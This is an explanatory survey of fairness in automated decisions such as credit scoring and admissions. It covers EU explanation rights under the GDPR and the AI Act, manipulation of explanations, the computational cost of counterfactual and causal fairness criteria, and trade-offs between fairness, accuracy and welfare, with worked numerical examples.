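The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the leading case on what this means, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025).

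The firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). If it claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests involved (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that publishing the algorithm would not be enough, but that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. This comes close to requiring a counterfactual explanation. It would not necessarily tell Ella what she could do, because the court asked about variations in the data and not about the actions open to her.

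The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the same court had interpreted this broadly, holding that a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A newer directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. According to SmarterArticles, it lets borrowers request human intervention, a clear explanation, a chance to express their point of view, and a review. Of the laws described here, this directive is closest to the legal idea of a fair procedure, and it gives borrowers a say, which measures based on inputs and attributions leave out.

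Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system used for certain high-risk purposes, such as credit scoring or recruitment, and the decision significantly harms someone. That organisation must provide the explanation, even if a person made the final decision.

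It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed that summer postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending text on EUR-Lex leaves Article 86 unchanged, so a refused borrower could argue that the right has applied since August 2026. A bank could reply that no system is high-risk until the classification rules apply. Systems already in use when those rules take effect will mostly fall outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. Until that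 duty applies, many people may not know that such a system was involved.

### Gaming the rules and gaming the reasons

Lenders worry that people who know the rule will exploit it. Ella could borrow $5,000 from a relative for a week, deposit it and reapply. She would then get a loan she is no more likely to repay, which could harm both her and the bank. But a score that can be raised by a week's deposit is a poor score whether or not the lender explains it. The lender could use her average balance over a year instead. Advice that helps people become more able to repay, such as paying off other debts, benefits both borrower and lender.

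Lenders can also manipulate the explanations they give. If Dan's income and savings were both too low, a lender that also relied partly on his postcode could truthfully mention either one and leave the postcode out. Popoola and Sheppard describe a more elaborate version called fairwashing, in which a company builds a second model that looks fair and uses it to explain the first model's decisions.

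Counterfactual explanations have the advantage that a court or regulator with access to the real model can test them. If the lender tells Dan that an income of $4,000 would have been enough, an inspector can change that number in his file and run the model again. This shows whether the statement is true, but not whether the lender disclosed the most important reason. The statement can also go out of date if the lender replaces the model while Dan spends a year raising his income. He bears that risk unless the lender promises to honour its advice for some period.

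### Explanations that mislead

An accurate explanation may not show a person whether the decision was right. SmarterArticles describes a German paper arguing that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, reveal whether a decision was wrong. It also cites a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that the quality of explanations is systematically lower for demographic minorities, who may have the most need to challenge a decision.

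These are good reasons not to treat an explanation as proof that a model is fair. They matter less when the problem is a mistake in the file. The applicant with someone else's default on record only needs to see that the lender counted a default, not to understand the model, and applicants often know better than anyone whether such facts are true. If the facts are right but the rule is unsound, a refused person can seldom show this without help, usually from someone who can inspect the model or compare many decisions, such as a regulator.

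### Who bears the burden

Recourse also puts the work of reversing a refusal on the person refused. In the running case, the university applicant with 62 points needs 3 more to get in, but would have needed none as a member of the other group. Advice to study harder may be accurate and useful, but following it means making up for a disadvantage that, according to the university's own causal model, comes from group membership.

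Von Kügelgen and colleagues reply that measuring how difficult recourse is exposes this burden, and that society can then reduce it by changing people's circumstances. In the card company example, they argue that only a classifier that approved everybody or nobody could make recourse perfectly fair. They propose that the state subsidise the poorest members of the group with the wider spread of incomes. With the earlier figures, it would pay $15,000 to everyone in that group whose income is more than $15,000 below the average. This would cut the average shortfall of the group's refused applicants from about $16,000 to $9,200, much closer to the other group's $8,000.

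The subsidy would not get any recipient a card, because it is too small to lift any of them above the average. They would still have to earn the rest themselves, and taxpayers, not the card company, would have paid for the improvement.

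## What these criteria cost in computation and data

An organisation can calculate a group outcome metric in one pass over its decisions. For the university, a program reads 300 records, counts each in one cell of an eight-cell table, and then does a few divisions. Doubling the number of applicants doubles the work. The process-based and counterfactual criteria require more, but the hardest requirement to meet is often someone's time or a missing fact rather than computation.

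### Building a causal model

To apply counterfactual fairness, an expert in the field first has to decide which way each arrow in the causal graph points and, as Rosenblatt and Witter note, what kind of distribution produces each variable. Ma and colleagues say this takes a lot of time and labour, and that it is extremely hard to check whether the resulting model is correct.

FairLearning adds computation because it makes m copies of each record, turning n records into mn. With 500 samples per person, the survey of 21,790 law students would grow to about 10.9 million rows. The lender or university also has to sample again for every new applicant, whereas an ordinary classifier only evaluates a formula.

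Stronger assumptions reduce the computation needed. Under the deterministic Level 3 model, one regression per affected variable and one subtraction per person replace the sampling. Rosenblatt and Witter's simple rules need even less computation, since one uses only each group's average and spread and the other uses only a sorted list. Rosenblatt and Witter do not report running times.

Causal models also need enough data on every group, even when the dataset as a whole is large. In an example by Ma and colleagues, a minority makes up 10% of the records, and membership raises a person's education score by one unit. With so few of these records, the fitted model may miss this effect. If it does, a predictor that treats education as unaffected by race will carry the full one-unit effect into its predictions.

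### How hard counterfactual queries are

Once a model is complete, answering a counterfactual question is not much harder than answering an ordinary one. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022) proved this in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* for standard algorithms whose running time depends on the graph's **treewidth**, a measure of how densely connected it is. These algorithms remove variables one at a time, and each removal requires a table covering the variable and its remaining neighbours. The treewidth w is one less than the number of variables in the largest table, when variables are removed in the order that keeps this table smallest. For n two-valued variables, the work grows roughly as n × 2^w.

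For counterfactuals, the algorithm uses a **twin network**, which contains a second copy of every variable that has a cause. The two copies represent the actual and the imagined world and share the same background factors. The program enters the known facts in the first half, then makes the intervention and computes the answer in the second. Han and colleagues show that if the original graph has treewidth w, the twin network's treewidth is at most 2w + 1. The university's graph has a treewidth of 2, so its twin's could be as high as 5, but it is also 2.

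In the worst case, moving from a graph to its twin network squares the maximum table size. For a graph of treewidth 10, the maximum rises from 2,048 entries to 4.2 million, which a computer can handle easily. At treewidth 25, it rises from 67 million to 4.5 × 10^15, which is difficult to handle. The worst case seems to be rare, however. In tests on random networks of 50 to 300 variables, the twin's treewidth was always less than double the original's, and often much less.

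This result requires a fully specified model, including the distribution of the background factors. The problem is much harder if that distribution has to be reconstructed from data. *Causal Expectation-Maximisation* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) proves that causal inference is then NP-hard even for polytrees, which are graphs with at most one route between any two variables. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

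Checking whether a set of claims is consistent is harder still. An auditor might have some admission rates, the result of an experiment and a lender's claim about counterfactuals, and want to know whether any causal model fits them all. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023) shows that, for claims about probabilities or interventions, this problem is among the hardest in a class called succ∃R. Problems in this class amount to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution, when the system can be exponentially longer than its description. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) shows that counterfactual claims fall in the same class when the causal graph is given, so in the worst case they are no harder to check than claims about probabilities alone, which are already very hard to check.

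### Ranges instead of single answers

If a counterfactual quantity is not identifiable, more computation will not produce a single correct value, but it may be possible to calculate a range. Suppose an auditor knows only that the university admits 100 of 150 applicants from the first group and 50 of 150 from the second, and that group membership is effectively random. The auditor wants to know how many of the 100 people refused in the second group would have been admitted as members of the first. If all 150 had belonged to the first group, about 100 would have been admitted. At most 50 of those are people who were admitted as members of the second group, so at least 50 of the refused would have been admitted, and possibly all 100. The university's own model gives 50, and the altered model, in which background factors that help one group hurt the other, gives 100.

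Larger models rarely allow such a short calculation. Zaffalon and colleagues start with a guess at the distribution of the background factors, adjust it until the model reproduces the data, and compute the answer. They repeat this from other starting points, and the lowest and highest answers form the range. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) develops the same approach. Every run takes more computation, but too few runs can give a range that is too narrow, which would make an audit look more certain than it is.

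### Many graphs, or only part of one

Uncertainty about the causal graph multiplies the computation, because each candidate graph needs its own equations and counterfactuals. The COMPAS audit by Valério and colleagues produced 1,061 graphs, or 352 after they ruled out implausible arrows. With 1,230 people in the test data, that makes about 1.3 million counterfactual records, or 433,000 with the restrictions, and each of the three classifiers scored all of them. Each fit took little computation because the equations were linear. For the larger Adult census dataset, they resampled the data 10 times instead of 100, but still had 470 graphs and 4.6 million counterfactual records before adding restrictions.

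Some methods need only a partly known causal graph. Algorithms that search for causal graphs usually leave some links without a direction because the data fit either one, so several graphs remain possible. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) determine which variables the protected attribute A affects in all, some or none of these graphs, without listing them.

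For example, suppose undirected links join A to B and A to C, arrows run from B and C to T, and no link joins B and C. The links cannot both point into A, because that would leave a recognisable pattern in the data and the search would have drawn them as arrows. So whichever graph is right, A affects T through B or C. For each variable, the work is at most proportional to the number of variables it might directly affect, times the number of links. With 5 such variables and 60 links, that is around 300 steps.

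Zuo and colleagues also prove that if nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute, a modeller can achieve counterfactual fairness as if the whole graph were known. This removes much of the expert work, but it assumes there are no hidden common causes and no selection into the data. Usable inputs are still scarce when race or sex affects nearly everything in the file.

Ma and colleagues' method, CLAIRE, does not need a causal graph supplied in advance. It learns to generate counterfactual versions of each record and penalises differences between the predictions for them. They concede that achieving counterfactual fairness with no causal model is impossible in principle, so they make general assumptions instead. One is that the direct causes of the outcome are related to it in the same way in every group. This assumption fails if employers pay one race less than another for the same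 education, which is the kind of unfairness the criterion is supposed to remove.

### Pairs of people

Individual fairness needs no causal model, but it sets a constraint for every pair of people. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 people require 49,995,000 constraints. A group ten times as large requires about a hundred times as many constraints.

Sometimes most of these checks are redundant. If the distance between applicants depends only on their test scores, the university can sort them by score and check only neighbours. When no two neighbours' chances of admission differ by more than the distance between them, no other pair can break the rule, because the distance between any two applicants is the sum of the distances between neighbours from one to the other. This cuts 50 million checks to 9,999. A distance that combines many inputs usually has no such shortcut.

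Checking the people on file also proves nothing about future applicants. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 1,048,576 possible files and about 550 billion pairs, and with continuous inputs the number is infinite. An auditor can often check a simple formula for every pair by looking at its slope. The university's lottery adds 5 percentage points to an applicant's chance for each extra test point, which is the most the distance allows. Neural networks are much harder to check. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so large networks may be impractical to verify fully. Testing random pairs takes little computation and can reveal a violation, but it can't show that there are none.

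### The price of an attribution

Metrics that compare explanations of a model's decisions require computing those explanations first. Exact SHAP values require the model's average output for every subset of the inputs. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 subsets, and each additional input doubles that number. Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues showed in 2021 that the exact calculation can be intractable even for logistic regression with independent inputs.

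For decision trees, an algorithm by Scott Lundberg and colleagues computes exact Shapley values in time proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 steps. The values are exact only when missing inputs are handled by following both branches of a split and weighting each by the number of training records that went that way.

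For other models, the usual solution is to sample orders at random. In the earlier lending example, income adds 20 or 30 points depending on the order, so an estimate of its attribution from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.5 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so reducing it to 0.05 points would take 10,000 orders. This noise affects both groups in a comparison, so it is more likely to hide a small difference in reasoning than to create one.

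Wang and colleagues timed their metric on logistic models. They used a single processor core and compared SHAP with faster methods, including integrated gradients, which rely on the model's slopes:

| Data | Inputs | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4 | 3.4 s | 0.11 s |
| Law school | 6 | 9.4 s | 0.15 s |
| Dutch census | 10 | 69.1 s | 0.15 s |
| Adult census | 11 | 128.8 s | 0.25 s |
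| Bank marketing | 13 | 127.0 s | 0.17 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 145.4 s | 0.14 s |

SHAP's running time nearly doubled when the number of inputs rose from 10 to 11, as it would for an exact sum. It hardly rose with more inputs, which suggests that the software had switched to sampling. At the rate for 11 inputs, an exact sum over 23 inputs would have taken about six days. Across all nine datasets, SHAP averaged 85 seconds and integrated gradients averaged a quarter of a second. Even 85 seconds is negligible for a yearly audit. The difference matters more to a developer comparing thousands of versions of a model. However, the faster methods work only on models whose gradients can be calculated, which rules out decision trees.

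Finding which inputs cause a difference in reasoning takes longer. Wang and colleagues needed 18 to 280 seconds per real dataset to do this for neural networks. Dataset size had little effect on any of these times, because the metric always uses explanations for 100 pairs of people.

### Surveys and subsets of inputs

The process fairness score of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues takes almost no computation for a given set of inputs, but it relies on surveys that collected 5,400 answers for the 9 inputs in the COMPAS data and 18,000 for the 30 in the New York police data. Wang and colleagues object that such surveys are costly and hard to extend to new tasks. But the cost doesn't grow with the number of applicants, so a large lender could use one survey for millions of decisions.

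The main computation is the search for the best set of inputs. Nine inputs have only 512 combinations, but 30 have 1.1 billion. To search these, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used **submodularity**, the property that adding an input to a large set changes a quantity by no more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. The process fairness score has this property, as in the earlier example where adding race lowered the score less once the tool already used age.

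An example with accuracy shows how the property saves work. Suppose there are ten future reoffenders, and four inputs each allow a classifier to identify some of them:

| Input | Reoffenders identified | Gain if added first | Gain after P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1–6 | 6 | – |
| Q | 5–9 | 5 | 3 |
| R | 1–4 | 4 | 0 |
| S | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The search picks P, then measures Q again and finds a gain of 3. R's earlier gain was 4, so the search has to measure R again too. S's gain was only 1 at the start, and gains never grow, so S can't beat Q and the search can skip it. Even without skipping, choosing one input at a time from 30 takes at most 465 classifiers.

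Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' method is more elaborate because it also has to drop inputs. When they raised the permitted unfairness to 0.55 in the COMPAS data, the best set dropped several inputs so that it could include age. Real accuracy is only approximately submodular, so the method's mathematical guarantees may not hold. Still, its results were very close to the best possible wherever the researchers could check them against an exhaustive search. When they instead set a minimum accuracy and looked for the fairest set, the method sometimes fell just short. With all 30 inputs, this happened in 6 of 21 runs, by at most 0.006.

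### Finding the best policy

Nilforoshan and colleagues show that finding the most useful policy under a causal fairness criterion takes surprisingly little computing if the relevant probabilities are known. Let dᵢ be the chance of admission for applicants with file i, pᵢ their share of all applicants, and uᵢ the value of admitting one of them. The college then has to solve:

maximise Σ dᵢpᵢuᵢ, subject to Σ dᵢpᵢ ≤ b and 0 ≤ dᵢ ≤ 1

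Here b is the share of applicants it has room for. This is a linear program, because the unknown dᵢ are never multiplied together, and standard software solves such problems quickly. Counterfactual fairness adds one linear equation for each file:

dᵢ = Σ qᵢⱼdⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is the probability that someone with file i would have had file j in the other group. At the university, an applicant with A = 1 and 62 points would certainly have had 70 points with A = 0, so these two files must have the same chance of admission. If scores come in whole points, the university's model allows 25 scores in each group, which gives 50 unknowns and at most 50 such equations. Individual fairness would need 1,225 pairwise constraints for the same files.

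Path-specific fairness, counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness also each reduce to a single linear program. Counterfactual predictive parity does not, because it concerns the share of refused applicants who would have graduated, and that share depends on whom the college refuses. Fixing the share at some value gives a linear program, which must then be solved again for other values. For a yes-or-no outcome, trying every whole percentage from 0 to 100 would take 101 programs and give an approximate answer. An outcome with more possible values requires a search in more dimensions.

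Finding the probabilities is the hardest part. For counterfactual equalized odds, the college has to know how likely refused applicants were to graduate if admitted. For counterfactual fairness, it needs every qᵢⱼ, which can't be found from admissions records without further assumptions. This gets harder with more inputs, because twenty yes-or-no inputs allow over a million different files, and a college with 10,000 applicants will never have seen most of them. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider effects along particular causal routes even harder to estimate, and note that using either historical records or randomised trials usually involves substantial difficulties.

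## What these criteria cost in accuracy and welfare

An organisation that adopts one of these criteria will usually predict less accurately, even with a complete causal model and a fast computer. The most accurate predictor uses all the helpful information in a person's file, and a fairness criterion forbids some uses of that information. When both are judged against the same outcomes, the best predictor that satisfies the criterion can at most match the best unconstrained one.

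### Where the loss comes from

Suppose an outcome follows the equation

Y = 2A + U + noise

Half of the people have A = 1 and half have A = 0. The background factor U is independent of A and can be determined exactly from the file, and the noise averages zero. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is 2A + U, the average outcome given everything in the file. Its only error is the noise.

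A counterfactually fair prediction must stay the same when A changes and U does not, so it can depend only on U. Because A averages ½, the average outcome given U is 1 + U. Apart from noise, this prediction is 1 too low when A = 1 and 1 too high when A = 0. The squared error is 1 in both cases, so the mean squared error rises by 1, however large the noise is.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, generalise this. They assume that A and U are independent and that a person's file and group together determine U. The best counterfactually fair predictor then averages the unconstrained predictions for the actual person and their counterfactual version, weighted by the groups' shares of the population:

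f_CF(x, a) = P(A = a) f(x, a) + P(A = a′) f(x′, a′)

Here x′ is the file the person would have had in group a′. In the example, the average of 2 + U and U is 1 + U. The increase in mean squared error is:

Var(A) × E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²]

Var(A) is ¼ for an even split and the gap is 2 for everyone, so the average loss is ¼ × 2² = 1. If group membership had half the effect on the outcome, the loss would be a quarter as large. The loss also shrinks when one group is small, but the small group then bears most of it. If only 10% of people had A = 1, the fair prediction would be 0.2 + U and the average loss 0.36, but predictions would be 1.8 too low for the minority and only 0.2 too high for the majority.

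For yes-or-no outcomes under the usual logarithmic measure of error, the added error equals the information that group membership carries about the outcome among people with the same background factors. Generali Lince and colleagues similarly prove that when their method corrects a finished model, the added error can't exceed the measured unfairness of the best unconstrained predictor.

The university in the running case wants students who will graduate, so the loss matters to it. Suppose everyone who scores at least 65 has an 80% chance of graduating and everyone below has a 20% chance, which fits the original table. With the counterfactually fair pass marks of 69 and 61, the university admits 25 fewer applicants from the first group and 25 more from the second. It loses 20 expected graduates and gains 5, so the expected total falls from 120 to 105.

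These formulas assume that the modeller knows the true counterfactuals. Zhou and colleagues show that the fairness guarantee weakens in proportion to the error in the counterfactuals. If a predicted grade changes by at most 0.05 for each test point and the counterfactual scores are wrong by at most 4 points, the predictions for a person's two versions can differ by up to 0.2. In simulations with the true counterfactuals, their method and two earlier ones were all perfectly fair, and theirs had the smallest error. Adding noise to the counterfactuals tended to make all three less fair and less accurate. On simulated law-school records with sex as the protected attribute, an ordinary predictor had the lowest error, as in the earlier law-school experiments.

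### The price of each route

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, put a separate price on each causal route, which they call its path-specific excess loss. It is the increase in prediction error when a predictor that already blocks some routes has to block one more. Suppose A affects Y directly and through a mediator W:

W = 2A + V

Y = A + W + noise

A is again an even split, and V has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear predictors are:

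| Routes blocked | Predictor | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | A + W | 0 |
| Direct | ½ + W | 0.25 |
| Indirect | A + 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1.5 | 3.25 |

(Plečko and Bareinboim's own formulas would give different figures, because they leave out the constant term and mistakenly halve one cross-term.)

Blocking the direct route increases the loss by 0.25 if done first and by 1.25 if done after blocking the indirect route. Plečko and Bareinboim average the increases over both orders, as SHAP does for inputs, which gives 0.75 for the direct route and 2.5 for the indirect one.

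Part of this loss of accuracy is avoidable. A linear predictor can close the indirect route only by ignoring W, which also discards V, even though V is unrelated to group membership. A counterfactually fair predictor can recover V as W − 2A and predict 1.5 + V, with an added error of 2.25. In that predictor a direct effect cancels the indirect one, which is forbidden under a rule that applies to each route separately.

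Plečko and Bareinboim measured these trade-offs with neural networks on three datasets. For two of them they used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. On the COMPAS data, blocking the indirect effect of race through criminal history and the current charge reduced AUROC by about 12% and narrowed the gap between groups by about 5%. Blocking the spurious effect of age and sex reduced AUROC by 6% and narrowed the gap by 3%, while blocking the direct effect barely reduced AUROC. They conclude that blocking the spurious effect narrows the gap most relative to the loss in AUROC, though its ratio (0.50) is close to that of the indirect effect (0.42) for such rounded figures.

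On a set of credit-card records, with sex as the protected attribute, blocking the indirect effect lowered AUROC by 5% and narrowed the gap by only 1.5%. The other effects were close to zero, so blocking them did not measurably change AUROC or the gap. In the census data on government salaries, blocking the indirect effect again reduced accuracy the most, but blocking the direct effect narrowed the pay gap the most per unit of accuracy lost.

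Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They point out that earlier studies that found little or no trade-off often used equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies. Such a predictor violates counterfactual fairness, however, whenever group membership affects the outcome. The size of the accuracy loss can also matter legally, because some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a sufficient loss as part of a business-necessity defence.

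### When the records are wrong

All these losses are measured against recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, part of the loss may be an illusion.

Suppose employees' true performance is 1 + U + noise, but a prejudiced supervisor adds a point to the rating of everyone with A = 1 and deducts one from everyone with A = 0. The ratings then follow the first equation, Y = 2A + U + noise. The fair predictor, 1 + U, predicts these ratings less accurately than the unconstrained predictor, with an error larger by 1. But it predicts true performance more accurately, with an error smaller by 1, because the unconstrained predictor reproduces the supervisor's adjustments.

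Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the ratings show a gap of 2 between people with the same U, the true gap is g, and the ratings are right on average. The added error against true performance is (2 − g)²/4 for the unconstrained predictor and g²/4 for the fair one:

| True gap | Unconstrained predictor | Fair predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
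| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The fair predictor is more accurate if the supervisor's bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves a result of this kind for a group outcome metric. When training records undercount a disadvantaged group or wrongly label its qualified members as unqualified, training under equal opportunity recovers the most accurate classifier for the true data, for a range of such biases. For example, suppose two groups each have 100 qualified applicants, and the application files show exactly who is qualified. The training records label all 100 as qualified in the first group, but only a random 40 in the second. A predictor that minimises errors against these records rejects all 100 in the second group, because most are labelled unqualified. Equal opportunity requires the same acceptance rate among applicants recorded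 as qualified, so an employer that accepts the first group's 100 must also accept the second group's 40. Nothing in the files distinguishes those 40 from the other 60, so the employer must correctly accept all 100.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints and kinds of bias. One condition is that the most accurate classifier for the true data is fair. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) similarly assumes that an unbiased label exists and that a biased but otherwise well-meaning person altered it.

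These conditions fail when injustice causes a real difference in risk, as with the borrower who loses a job to prejudice and then defaults. Silva gives a similar example, a business owner who is more likely to default because local customers are ethnically prejudiced. Better measurement would not reduce the loss of accuracy in these cases, and a lender that ignores the effect of prejudice will lose money. Counterfactual fairness may still be the right standard for this lender, but defenders of the standard have to argue that somebody should bear the cost.

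A prejudiced supervisor and a prejudiced public can both produce Y = 2A + U + noise, so no one can tell from the records which situation produced them. It helps to know who records the outcome and how. Supervisors' ratings and arrests depend heavily on someone's judgement or attention, whereas records of missed loan payments depend on them much less.

### A college that values graduates and diversity

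Accuracy is only a means to something else, such as more graduates or fewer defaults. Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore studied what the causal criteria do to those results. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with room for half of them. A third belong to a target group with fewer educational opportunities, E, which affect preparation, M, and the test score, T:

E = 1 + noise, or 0 + noise in the target group

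M = E + noise

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7 × noise

The noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. These equations imply average scores of 60 in the larger group and 51 in the target group. The chance of graduating depends on preparation and admission. An admitted applicant with average preparation for their group has a 73% chance of graduating in the larger group and a 50% chance in the target group. Rejected applicants may still graduate elsewhere. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score.

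The value of admitting someone with file x is:

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ if the applicant is in the target group

The parameter λ measures how much a stakeholder values diversity. With λ = ¼, admitting a member of the target group is worth as much as admitting someone outside it whose chance of graduating is 25 percentage points higher. Nilforoshan and colleagues used this value to find the best policy under each criterion, then compared those policies with the ones that stakeholders with any λ of zero or more would prefer.

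One policy **Pareto dominates** another if no stakeholder thinks it is worse and at least one thinks it is better. It strongly dominates if every stakeholder thinks it is better. A policy that produces both more graduates and more diversity than another strongly dominates it for these stakeholders.

Every undominated policy uses one threshold for each group. If a college admits a weaker applicant and refuses a stronger one from the same group, it can swap them and expect more graduates with the same diversity, so no stakeholder would object to the swap.

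For each causal criterion tested in the simulation, another policy strongly dominated the best policy that satisfied the criterion. The criteria were counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, principal fairness, counterfactual equalized odds and counterfactual predictive parity. Under both counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, the college could only hold a lottery that gave each applicant a one-half chance of admission. Path-specific fairness here blocked the path from race through opportunities to the test score.

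Everyone would prefer some other policy to the lottery, because the college could admit the half of each group that scored highest on the test, which would keep the racial balance and produce more graduates. It could then give a few more places to the target group and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

### Why this happens almost everywhere

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the simulation's result holds for almost every distribution of applicants. Each policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness or path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness) has an alternative that strongly dominates it.

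If applicants can have only finitely many combinations of characteristics and outcomes, a distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such lists has a volume. "Almost every" means that the exceptions take up none of that volume, so a distribution drawn at random from any smooth probability density over the set has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem uses an extension of this idea to infinitely many combinations.

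The proof compares the number of conditions with the number of thresholds. With two groups, an efficient policy has two thresholds to choose. Filling exactly half of the places determines one threshold once the other is known, and requiring equal admission rates among future graduates determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds also requires equal rates among people who would not graduate. No threshold is left to adjust, so the policy can meet this last condition only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicants would break it.

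Four assumptions matter most:

- Stakeholders agree on how to rank members of the same group and on whether any given applicant is worth admitting at all. They disagree only about how to trade one group off against another.
- No sizeable block of applicants has exactly the same value. The step from 20% to 80% in the university example violates this.
- Each group includes some applicants worth admitting.
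- For principal and path-specific fairness, the information W that defines whom to compare takes finitely many values. For path-specific fairness, at least two of these must occur in every group. This still covers counterfactual fairness, because a policy that treats every individual file fairly also does so on average over broader categories.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the same result for the non-causal version of equalized odds, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer ordinary error-rate metrics. A college can satisfy demographic parity and still be efficient, for example by admitting the top half of each group, because parity imposes only one condition on two groups.

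Counterfactual predictive parity is also less restrictive, because it concerns only rejected applicants. An efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it, but Nilforoshan and colleagues show that none can in one common situation, where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and the chances in both groups follow beta distributions with the same concentration.

The theorem also doesn't establish how much better the alternative is. A policy that produces only one more graduate and one more student from the target group strongly dominates, but few people would give up a fairness principle for that. The lottery is a much more serious problem.

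### How fairness can force a lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues derive the lottery by considering the file with the highest chance of admission under a policy that satisfies path-specific or counterfactual fairness for every file. If that chance is 90%, fairness requires it to equal the average chance over all the files the applicant might have had in the other group, weighted by their probabilities. None of those chances can exceed 90%, so the average can reach 90% only if they all equal 90%.

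If the applicant could have had any file in the other group, everyone in that group must have a 90% chance. Any applicant in the first group must have a chance equal to an average of the chances in the other group, so theirs is also 90%. Everyone therefore has the same chance, and a college with room for half the applicants has to set it at 50%.

The key condition is that any file in one group could have been any file in the other, even if the probability is tiny. Inputs that the protected attribute does not affect are an exception. If the college also recorded age, and race did not affect age, admission could depend only on age, not on test scores.

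The condition fails if group membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount. Each file then has exactly one counterpart, and thresholds that differ by that amount are counterfactually fair, as in the university example. Such a policy can also be efficient. Zhou and colleagues study this case too, since they assume that U can be determined from the file. This explains why they find a limited loss of accuracy while Nilforoshan and colleagues find that the test score becomes useless.

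In the simulation, the lottery depends on the product term EM in the test equation. Moving an applicant from the target group to the other group raises the score by 9 + E + M points, and the college can't see E or M. Without the EM term, the increase would be 8 points for everyone, and the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting the two groups' pass marks 8 points apart.

Nilforoshan and colleagues think constant shifts are rare in practice, and they are surely right. But the change from thresholds to a lottery also comes from requiring exact fairness. If the two potential scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.99 instead of 1, exact fairness permits only a lottery. Yet if the college admitted the top half of each group, only about 4.5% of decisions would differ in the counterfactual world. A college that tolerated that many differences could keep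 its thresholds.

### Choosing the fairest efficient policy

In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) first find the efficient policies, those under which neither of the two groups can do better without the other doing worse, and then choose the fairest of them. The usual approach is to set a fairness constraint first and then look for the best policy that meets it.

The order matters because the easiest way to achieve equality is sometimes to help nobody. If fairness means that a programme benefits two groups equally, a programme that admits nobody is perfectly fair. Viviano and Bradic's method rules out such a programme because using the available places would help at least one group and harm neither.

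They tested the method on the 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme whom Bian and colleagues later studied. About a quarter were women, and the programme could take at most 150 people. The table shows the estimated share of each sex who would work in a start-up under different rules:

| Rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall result, sex allowed as an input | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Best overall result without sex as an input | 28.8% | 28.5% |
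| The same, but women must benefit at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Efficient rule with the smallest gap in admission rates | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The constrained rule in the third row is worse for both sexes than the rule in the first, even though the constraint was meant to protect women. The difference for men is small enough to be chance in a dataset of this size. With another set of inputs, the constrained rule was slightly better for men, so the constraint doesn't always harm both groups.

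Viviano and Bradic also tried a counterfactual measure based on envy. One sex envies the other if its members would expect better results with the other sex's characteristics and admission rule. With these inputs, the efficient policy with the least envy gave the same results as the first row.

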